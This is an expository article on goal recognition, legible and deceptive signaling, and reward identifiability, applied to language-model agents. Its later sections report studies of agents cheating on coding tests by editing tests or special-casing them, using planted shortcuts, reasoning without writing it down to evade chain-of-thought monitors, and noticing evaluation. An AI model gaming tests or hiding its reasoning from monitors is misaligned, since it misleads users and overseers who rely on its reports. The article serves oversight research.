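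Turning right adds no steps for a porter going to the right gate, but it adds two for a porter going left. The turn is therefore credible only if misleading the officer is worth less than two steps to a left-bound porter. A second step to the right increases the left-bound porter's detour to four steps. The detour stays at four all the way up the right wall, so watching for longer doesn't help the officer rule out a left-bound porter who is willing to walk four extra steps to mislead.

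A designer can make the signal more credible by lengthening the detour that imitation requires. Suppose partitions divide the hall so that porters can cross between the two sides only at the entrance. A left-bound porter that starts up the right side must then go all the way back to the entrance. If it goes as far as the right gate before turning back, its detour adds 12 steps, compared with four without the partitions.

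The observer models in legible planning don't account for deception. They treat a wasted step as unlikely, however much the actor might gain from it. Suppose equal numbers of porters go to the left-hand and right-hand gates, and one in ten of those going left imitates a porter going right. An officer who sees a porter walk up the right side can't be more than 91% sure that it is going to the right-hand gate, however legible its route.

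If the actor always gains by misleading the observer, full honesty isn't stable. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) finds that such a game has no equilibrium in which the actor fully reveals its type, although in some cases it reveals part of the truth. When the two sides share an interest, the actor has no reason to pretend to be another type, and the observer can believe even a signal that takes no effort to send. Legible behaviour can therefore show which goal a cooperative robot has, but it is poor evidence that the robot is cooperative.

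### Friendly and hostile observers together

An actor may want one observer to know its goal and another not to. This is possible only if the observers see or know different things, because observers who see the same behaviour and draw the same inferences will always hold the same beliefs.

Yammanuru and colleagues tested a planner that weighs the interests of a friendly observer against those of a hostile one. In two simulated cases, one observer's field of view lay entirely inside the other's. In both, the planner's routes were less legible to the friendly observer than a straight line (0.390 versus 0.431 in one case and 0.369 versus 0.442 in the other).

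The planner uses a fixed model of each observer. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that real observers learn, so an observer who has seen the same trick several times may recognise it. The wcd covers one walk at a time, so it leaves out the advantage an officer gains by keeping records of earlier visits.

### Observers who reason differently

A designer can often choose the observer. If a program watches the hall, the designer can give it the list of goals and the budget used to calculate the wcd, and have it eliminate goals by the same rule. This makes the fourth premise true by construction. A robot that moves legibly for a person can't set how that person reasons, so it has to predict what they will think.

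Masters and Vered distinguish between working out an actor's goal and working out what an observer will believe the goal to be. The observer's belief may be wrong, but most models assume that the observer doesn't make mistakes. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (Treger and Kaminka, 2022) considers whether algorithms based on the actor's rationality recognise goals as people do, and cites experiments by Berkovitz as a challenge to those algorithms.

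The best reply is to test the model on the people who will watch the robot. In the experiments described earlier, the fit was much closer for a dot in a maze than for a real robot arm. A model that fits newcomers may also fit them less well once they are used to the robot.

### The privacy objection

A person may have good reasons to keep her destination private. Keren and colleagues' first example is an airport that tracks its passengers for security, and they say a system might recognise people's goals to help them or to stop them. Their usual constraint keeps each passenger's walk as short as before, but it doesn't protect her privacy. The barrier removes the routes that would have kept her gate unclear, and she may never learn why it is there.

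The objection is weaker when early recognition benefits the person observed. Keren and colleagues describe a smart home for someone with a disability, where moving the furniture could help the system notice sooner that the person is approaching a hot oven. This is a good reason to redesign the home if the resident agrees, but it doesn't justify a similar redesign of a public building, where people have not agreed to it and the operator may use the information against them.

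Another reply is that the same methods can protect privacy, since a designer can use them to find layouts that keep goals ambiguous. This doesn't require anyone to lie. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish obfuscation, which leaves several goals plausible, from deception, which makes a false goal look more likely than the true one. But the designer controls the layout, so the methods protect passengers only if the designer wants them to or someone else requires it.

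A designer could also reveal less about agents' goals. An airport might need to know early that someone is heading for a restricted door, but not which gate an ordinary passenger will use. In the basic setting, the wcd is the highest value for any pair of goals, so the designer can instead take the highest value among only the pairs that include the restricted door. Redesign would then aim to make the door easier to distinguish from the gates as a goal, without deliberately making the gates easier to tell apart.

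## When the goal is an unknown reward function

An officer who has no list of gates can still use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a passenger's reward function from her behaviour. If the inferred function is right, the officer could use it to predict what she would do in places where nobody has watched her.

The difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If a passenger gets the same reward whatever she does, every walk is as good as any other, so a constant reward fits anything she might do. Multiplying all her rewards by the same positive number changes only the units. Adding the same number to every reward makes no difference either, provided the rewards go on forever. (If they stop at the gate and each step costs 1 point, adding 2 points to every step would make it worth her while to dawdle.)

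### Potential-based shaping

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward function that different kinds of data can't reveal. One of them, which they credit to Ng and colleagues (1999), is potential-based shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

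$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. What the agent gains by entering a state it gives back on leaving. The total for every plan that starts in s therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the best plan stays the best.

Suppose a passenger is in either the departure hall or a lounge, and each minute she can stay or go through the door to the other. She earns 1 point for every minute she begins in the lounge, and γ is 0.5. In the table, Φ is 2 for the lounge and 0 for the hall.

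| What she does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the hall | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Enters the lounge | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Stays in the lounge | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| Leaves the lounge | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |

With the original reward she likes being in the lounge, while with the shaped one she likes going in, dislikes leaving, and doesn't care how long she stays. From the hall, going in and staying is worth 1 point under both rewards. From the lounge, every plan is worth 2 points less with the shaped reward. The officer couldn't learn which reward is hers by watching her, even for years.

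Suppose the airport now locks the door, and an attendant lets in anyone who waits. A passenger who likes being in the lounge will wait. An officer who had settled on the shaped rewards in the table would expect her to push at the locked door forever, earning 1 point a minute. Recalculating the shaping from where each action now leads would correct this prediction, but the officer doesn't know which part of the reward is shaping.

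### Learning more from several environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that no experiment can remove from the ambiguity that a better experiment could. For the rewards they consider, which depend only on the state, the only ambiguity that no experiment can remove is an added constant or a rescaling. They illustrate the other kind with an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x, passing a square y on the way. Its path doesn't show whether it values y a little or not at all. Adding walls that put x at least 11 steps away and y within 4 settles the question, because the agent then goes to y.

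They prove that an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities needs only about log(d/ε) environments to find the rewards of d states to within ε, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The agent must act optimally, its reward must not be constant, and the experimenter must see what it would do in every state. The agent first chooses between pairs of states in a knockout tournament that finds the best state, and a second tournament finds the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Many states can be tested in one environment, so 16 environments would give the reward of each of the 25 squares in the airport hall to within 0.01.

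Real experimenters can't change the environment so freely. When they have a limited set of environments to choose from, Amin and Singh suggest always picking the one that is sure to eliminate the most reward functions. They tested an approximate version on 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points on some square. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 points with chosen mazes and 0.97 with random ones, which is nearly the full value of a 1-point square.

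### Many tasks for the same person

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person whose private reward, such as a driver's concern for pedestrians, is the same in every task. Each task adds a known reward, such as points for parking. The known reward fixes the scale of the private one, leaving only an added constant ambiguous.

A learner that chooses the tasks needs about log(1/ε) demonstrations to learn a person's private reward to within ε, regardless of the number of states. The private reward must depend only on the state and lie between −1 and 1, the person must act optimally, and the learner must see how often she visits each state. In every state, the learner lets her choose between staying and moving to a reference state worth 0, and it varies the task reward between demonstrations. If she stays in the lounge when the task reward there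 is −0.25 but leaves when it is −0.5, the lounge is worth between 0.25 and 0.5 to her.

If someone else chooses the tasks, even with the aim of tripping the learner up, there is still a limit on how often it can go wrong. The person gives a demonstration only when the learner's policy falls short of hers by more than ε. With d equal to the number of states minus one, this can happen at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

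times. For the airport hall and a tolerance of 0.1 points per step, that is about 6,300 mistakes, too many to reassure anyone, though it is an upper limit. The authors also prove that any method must make a number of mistakes roughly proportional to d in the worst case.

The limit applies to mistakes, and a learner can stop making mistakes without knowing the reward. For example, if the task is the same every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration each time.

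### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider rewards that may also depend on the action. Their agent is noisy in much the same way as in Baker and colleagues' rule, but it takes its own future randomness into account. Suppose an observer knows the probability π(a|s) of every action in every state, the transition probabilities T, the discount factor and the noise level λ. For any function v of the states, exactly one reward function makes π optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

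$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The last two terms are shaping again, with Φ = −v. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find, but the policy provides only 40 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom.

A second policy for the same reward, in an environment with different transitions or a different discount factor, can remove this freedom. Each environment hides certain changes to the reward, and the condition is that no change except a constant is hidden in both. In symbols, if

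$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action, then w or w̃ must be constant. When this holds, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. The condition fails if, for example, the agent's actions never affect where it ends up.

The lounge example shows how changing the discount factor helps. Under Baker and colleagues' rule with β = 1, a passenger in the hall with γ = 0.5 goes straight in with probability 0.62, whichever reward she has. With γ = 0.9, waiting a minute loses her 0.9 points if she likes being in the lounge but only 0.1 if she likes going in. Her probability of going straight in is then 0.71 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, so the officer can tell the rewards apart by watching how often she hesitates. In Cao and colleagues' test, a program that knew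 one policy exactly found a wrong reward that reproduced it. Given a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, it recovered the reward up to a constant.

But hesitation is a faint signal, and a real observer has to estimate it from a limited number of demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a two-state example in which two environments barely meet the condition, because actions have no effect in one and almost none in the other. The opposite of the true reward then fits both experts' behaviour almost perfectly. An agent that used it in a third environment would lose about 4.81 points, where each step in the good state is worth 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are, and prove that a learned reward works in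 any environment if that difference is large enough for the accuracy of the data.

### Choosing the next environment

The nearest counterpart of goal recognition design comes from Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner watches an expert, updates its probabilities for the possible rewards, and then picks the environment T that achieves

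$$\max_{T}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\bigr].$$

The difference in brackets is what policy π would lose in T if the true reward were R. The learner finds the policy with the smallest average loss in each environment, then chooses an environment where even that loss is large.

Suppose the officer gives the two lounge rewards equal probability. With the ordinary door, going in and staying is best for both rewards, so the expected loss is 0. With the locked door, pushing loses 1 point if she likes being in the lounge and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5. Waiting loses 2 points if she likes going in and nothing otherwise, an average of 1. The smaller of these averages, 0.5, is greater than the ordinary door's 0, so the rule selects the locked door, where her first action is strong evidence of which reward she has. Kleine Buening and colleagues use rewards that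 depend only on the state, but the rule works the same way.

If the expected loss reaches 0 in every available environment, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in all of them. This does not guarantee an optimal policy in environments outside the set.

In a maze with three goal squares and strips of lava, the method found all three goals after three rounds of two demonstrations each. An expert in a fixed maze went only to the nearest goal. The researchers also tested simulated control tasks with 50 demonstrations per method. The table gives the average score in new environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level.

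| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Carefully chosen environments beat a single environment in every task, but they did not clearly beat randomly chosen ones. Random choice did slightly better in two tasks, and in the other two it did worse by less than twice the standard error. In Swimmer, copying the expert worked best because the same movements suited every version of the task.

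### Work from 2026

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds guarantees on the learner's loss. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add the most information. After the first phase, its worst loss across those environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner is given the expert's noise level.

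With 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100. The version covered by the proof needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it. The learner often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. A noisy expert's random wandering in such a maze shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same, though Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded these mazes as useless.

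*CRED* (2026) has the learner choose an environment and two routes through it, then ask a person which route they prefer. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) keeps one environment and pools data from many agents whose rewards are combinations of a few shared patterns. No single agent then has to visit every state, as long as other agents visit the ones it misses.

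### Two kinds of guarantee

Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) applies to a known list of goals and bounds how long an observer must wait during a single walk before the goal is clear. The identifiability theorems describe what would still be unknown after any amount of watching, not how soon in a walk the evidence arrives.

An officer can therefore be guaranteed to learn a passenger's gate early without being guaranteed to learn her preferences. With the barrier at the entrance, the passenger's first step reveals her gate, but not whether she would rather pass the shops or how far she would walk to avoid a crowd. The barrier may even make these preferences harder to learn, since it removes some of the choices that would have revealed them.

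Unlike goal recognition design, environment design for IRL doesn't have to keep goals as easy to reach as before, and can even use an unsolvable maze. That is acceptable when the actor is a paid demonstrator, but hardly when the actor is a traveler who needs to catch a flight.

### Whether the remaining ambiguity matters

By Skalse and colleagues' test, ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. An unknown constant added to every reward doesn't affect any prediction of what an agent will do in a task that never ends. An unknown scale is also harmless if the agent always acts optimally for that reward alone. But the scale matters if the officer wants to know whether a 5-point voucher would change a passenger's route, because her rewards and the voucher then need a common unit.

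Ambiguity about choices the agent has never had to make is more serious. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment can include a part that further demonstrations in the old environments will never reduce. It comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but didn't affect behaviour in any of the old ones. If every hall the officer has studied is on one level, more data from those halls won't show how a passenger feels about stairs.

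How much this matters depends on the environment in which the reward was learned. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first. To predict behaviour in a new hall, the officer needs only the parts of the reward function that affect choices there, but has to know something about the hall in advance to identify them.

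## Applying the results to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next. Someone who gives the agent a task wants to know early whether it is doing what they meant. Each part of a goal-recognition problem has a rough counterpart here.

| Part of the problem | In the airport | For a coding agent |
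|---|---|---|
| Actions | Steps between squares | Permitted tools and commands |
| Sensors | Cameras | Logs of commands and file changes |
| Candidate goals | The gates | What the user may have meant, and known shortcuts |
| Removing an action | A barrier | Withdrawing a permission |
| Adding a sensor | Another camera | Logging changes to another file |

An agent is easier to study than a passenger in two ways. A developer can log every command with little effort, and can run the same agent on the same task hundreds of times to learn how it behaves.

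### A failing test

In an invented example of how the measures apply, an agent has to make a failing test pass in a program with a bug. One agent's goal is to fix the bug, while another's is only to make the test pass. Both start by running the test and reading the code. The first agent then repairs the bug in three more steps, for a total of five. The second edits the test in one more step so that it accepts the wrong answer, for a total of three. The plans first differ at the third step, which reveals the goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is 2.

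A designer might lock the test file to prevent the shortcut. If no other shortcut exists, the second agent also has to repair the bug to make the test pass. Both agents then take the same five steps, and the wcd rises from 2 to 5.

The lock also removes evidence from an observer who reasons with probabilities. Suppose she starts with even odds and uses Baker and colleagues' rule with β = 1. Suppose also that while the file is open, the agent can either continue the repair or edit the test at every step after the two shared ones. The three repair steps then raise the probability that the agent wants the bug fixed to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.92. If the file is locked, the probability stays at 0.5.

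The user gets her repair either way, and if that is all she needs, the lock is a good idea. But she can't tell from the repair which agent she has, and this will matter on the next project, where someone may have left the test file open. As with the ambiguous rewards in the previous section, the two goals differ only in choices the agent can no longer make, so removing actions can hide a goal. Goal recognition design rules out this lock because it requires the fewest steps needed to reach each goal to stay the same, and the lock raises that number from three to five for passing the tests.

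Another design leaves the file editable, logs any change to it, and restores the original before the final check. An agent whose only goal is to pass then reveals that goal at the third step, and its edit does no damage. This works only if the agent doesn't know that the designer will restore the file.

### Real agents and real tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran a similar experiment on real models. They altered the tests in two standard sets of coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any pass had to come from a shortcut. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the harder set and 54% in another. In one version of the easier set, it passed only 2.9%.

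Making the test files read-only helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests. It did not stop other shortcuts, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The invented example assumed that read-only tests would rule out such shortcuts. These shortcuts are also harder to spot in a log of file changes, because the agent edits the same source files as it would for a genuine fix. Hiding the tests from the models cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but also made the models do worse on the original, solvable tasks.

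Adding an action also reduced cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The new option gives an agent whose goal is to follow the instructions an easy way to show it. But some of the improvement may have come from ending the session when an agent flagged a task, since agents that kept receiving feedback on failed attempts cheated more.

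*EvilGenie* (2025), another set of coding tasks with shortcuts, combines logs of file changes with other kinds of sensors: extra tests that the agent never sees, judgments by language models, and human review.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Inferring a goal from behaviour depends on the four premises in the section on cooperation, and the first two are especially doubtful for language-model agents.

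Nobody has a complete list of the goals a language-model agent might have. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies agents that look for the official solution in their surroundings instead of working it out. A badly prepared copy of a project may still contain its later history, including the fix. An agent that copies this fix makes a correct repair, so an observer who lists only "repair the bug" and "edit the test" as possible goals will choose the first. Adding "something else" to the list won't help much, as with the passenger going to the pharmacy. The list of possible actions is also incomplete. An agent that can run arbitrary commands can usually do the same thing in several ways, so withdrawing one permission may change little.

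The observer also doesn't know how the agent plans. Calculating the wcd requires a set of legal plans, and Abdelwahed and colleagues found that recognition can depend heavily on which plan an actor chooses, even when ordinary planning programs produce all the plans. A language model's behavior also depends on how its prompt is worded. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts, all telling the model not to modify the tests. GPT-5 cheated in more than 85% of the altered tasks in the easier set with the two loosest prompts, and in 1% with the strictest. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original tasks. A developer can estimate an agent's habits from repeated runs, but the estimate may not hold for a new prompt, let alone a new model.

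An agent may not have a single stable goal. The best evidence on this comes from the work most similar to goal recognition design.

### Planted shortcuts

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) placed text games inside a simulated file system and planted shortcuts there. Some games had a file containing the solution, and some had a bug in the rules. In two-player games, an agent could find a file with its opponent's instructions, or one that let it add text to what the opponent read. A program served as a sensor for every shortcut, automatically recording each use.

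Across 12 models and 21 games, agents used a planted shortcut in about 17% of runs on average. The table shows how much the rates varied within four of the models.

| Model | Read the solution file | Exploited the bug | Read the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% |
| o3 | 29% | 35% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% |

Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting doesn't predict what it will do in another. An agent with a fixed aim of winning by any means would presumably behave more consistently across settings. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some shortcuts are easier to find than others, and the prompts did not say whether the agent could read other files.

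Behaviour also changed during a run. When three of the models played ten word games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often played several before using the solution file. After that they almost always used it again. Perhaps the agent's goal changed, or perhaps its goal stayed the same and it only then discovered the file. An observer who assumes that the agent's goal is fixed and that the agent knows its surroundings would allow for neither explanation.

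Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a recorded shortcut doesn't always reveal intent, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity and a weak model may trigger the bug by accident. But they also found cases where models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning and then decided to break them. A record with no shortcuts is harder to interpret. Agents cheated less when the solution was harder to reach, but as with the locked test file, this may only mean that the shortcut had become less attractive.

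Roth and colleagues measure how often agents take a shortcut. They don't measure how long an observer must wait to tell whether an agent is taking one, or search for the layout that would reveal this soonest, as goal recognition design would require.

### Legible agents

Little or no published work appears to apply goal recognition design or legible planning directly to language-model agents. Recent research on legible behaviour still uses older settings. Faria and colleagues trained their agent teammates on grids, and Persiani and Hellström's method chooses among plans from classical planning programs.

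*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" in a different sense when discussing agents, to mean presenting an agent's plans, choice of tools and reasoning steps in terms that people can understand. An agent could meet this standard by reporting clearly after it has finished, whereas a legible robot shows its goal while there is still time to react.

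*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes agentic interpretability, which is closer to legible planning. The LLM builds a model of what its user knows and uses it to help the user understand the LLM. Like a legible planner, the LLM needs an observer model, but it communicates through conversation instead of through how it does the task.

In the failing-test example with the test file locked, a legible agent that wants the bug fixed might add a step to check its repair on a second input that the test doesn't cover. An agent that wants only to pass the test doesn't need this check, but could imitate it by taking one extra step. The check is therefore a credible signal only if the agent that wants only a pass would gain less from being mistaken for the other than from saving that step.

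### Language models as observers

Language models can also act as the observer, inferring an actor's goal from its actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on standard problems about stacking blocks, campus activities, deliveries and dock work. Each prompt contained a formal description of the task, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average), and some of the actor's actions. The model scored every goal and returned the highest-scoring one, or several if they tied. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. The table compares the models with a landmark-based recognition program.

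| Share of actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

When few actions had been seen, 39% of the goals the landmark program named were correct, compared with 28% for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS looks better at that stage if one ignores how many goals each named, which was 4.9 per problem for GPT-OSS and 1.3 for the program.

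GPT-4o seems to make some use of additional actions, so Gusmão and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that it fails to take in new evidence. They base this on its accuracy, which is no higher with all the actions than with a tenth of them. But GPT-4o also narrowed its answers, from an average of 4.1 goals at first to 1.8 at the end. If it had dropped goals at random, its accuracy would have fallen by about half.

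These results apply only to automated observers, because the actors followed plans from a standard test collection. Stronger models have also come out since. Still, the results show that the premise that the observer reasons as the designer expects doesn't always hold for language models. Even when it saw every action, GPT-5.4 left out the true goal in about a fifth of the problems.

Language models also have trouble recognising shortcuts in code. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the easier tasks but only 42% to 65% on the harder ones.

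### Written reasoning as a second channel

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. An observer can read this text as well as the log of actions. In the failing-test example, both agents take the same actions after the lock, so even a better log couldn't distinguish them. Their reasoning could, if one agent writes that a date calculation is wrong and the other writes that it can't edit the test.

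The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates several versions of the problem. The closest to goal recognition is influence, which concerns why a model behaved as it did. Another is process, which concerns the steps the model took to reach an answer.

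OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring an agent's reasoning can work much better than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends using such monitoring alongside other safety methods but warns that it may be fragile.

The theory of costly signals suggests that an agent's written reasoning is good evidence of its plan when the agent can solve a hard problem only by writing it out, because leaving out part of the plan will then make the agent do worse. This doesn't apply to an agent that can solve the problem without writing anything, since it loses nothing by writing nothing.

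AISI's tests suggest that language models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

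Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

An observer also cannot assume that the agent is unaware of being observed. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of runs. 凤凰网 also reports an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know a program is monitoring them.

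OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. This link is discouraging because predicting text well is also a large part of what makes a model capable.

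The evidence on models' deliberate control of their written reasoning is less settled. The same OpenAI study finds that reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, can increase this control, but in March 2026 OpenAI had reported that control was surprisingly poor and declined with more training after the initial stage. Greater control may not always make a model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between the two depended on what the models had to control and how the researchers measured monitorability.

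Written reasoning therefore gives an observer much stronger evidence when it reveals a bad goal than when it doesn't mention one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that this kind of monitoring requires and proposes that developers track an indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem, the earliest broken condition is where monitoring first failed.

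### Rewarding readable reasoning

A developer might try to preserve this evidence by rewarding agents for behaviour and reasoning that observers find clear. Legible planning does something similar, but it starts from the agent's true goal. A developer who doesn't know that goal can reward only

$$P(g_{\text{user}} \mid \text{behaviour}),$$

where $g_{\text{user}}$ is the goal the user wanted. If the agent has that goal, this comes to the same thing. An agent that wants only a pass, however, earns the reward by looking like an agent that wants the bug fixed. Training may then improve the appearance of the reasoning and leave the goal as it was.

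Planted shortcuts carry a similar risk. Roth and colleagues suggest using them in training as well as in tests, but an agent that loses reward for taking them may learn to avoid only the ones it recognises.

Leaving a model's reasoning out of the grading may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways reasoning could stop being informative. Some involve direct pressure, as when a developer trains a model against a monitor or accidentally lets the reasoning affect the grade. But training on the answer alone can also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

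Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer a different reply. They reward reasoning for being informative about what the model then does, whether or not it sounds good. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the output:

$$I(\text{text}; \text{output}) = H(\text{output}) - H(\text{output} \mid \text{text})$$

Here H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose an agent repairs the bug half the time and edits the test the other half, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which it will do. Its reasoning earns the full bit if it always shows which action will follow, and nothing if it is the same reassuring paragraph in both cases. Because the method uses no monitor, the model can't learn to satisfy one. The method also needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour.

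Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through compression, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not degraded this way, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the reasoning.

However, information about an agent's action does not always reveal its goal. With the test file locked, the agent makes the same repair whichever goal it has. The output is certain in advance, so the measure doesn't reward the agent for revealing the reason behind it. A habit of informative reasoning learned on other tasks might carry over to this one, but the reward doesn't ensure this.
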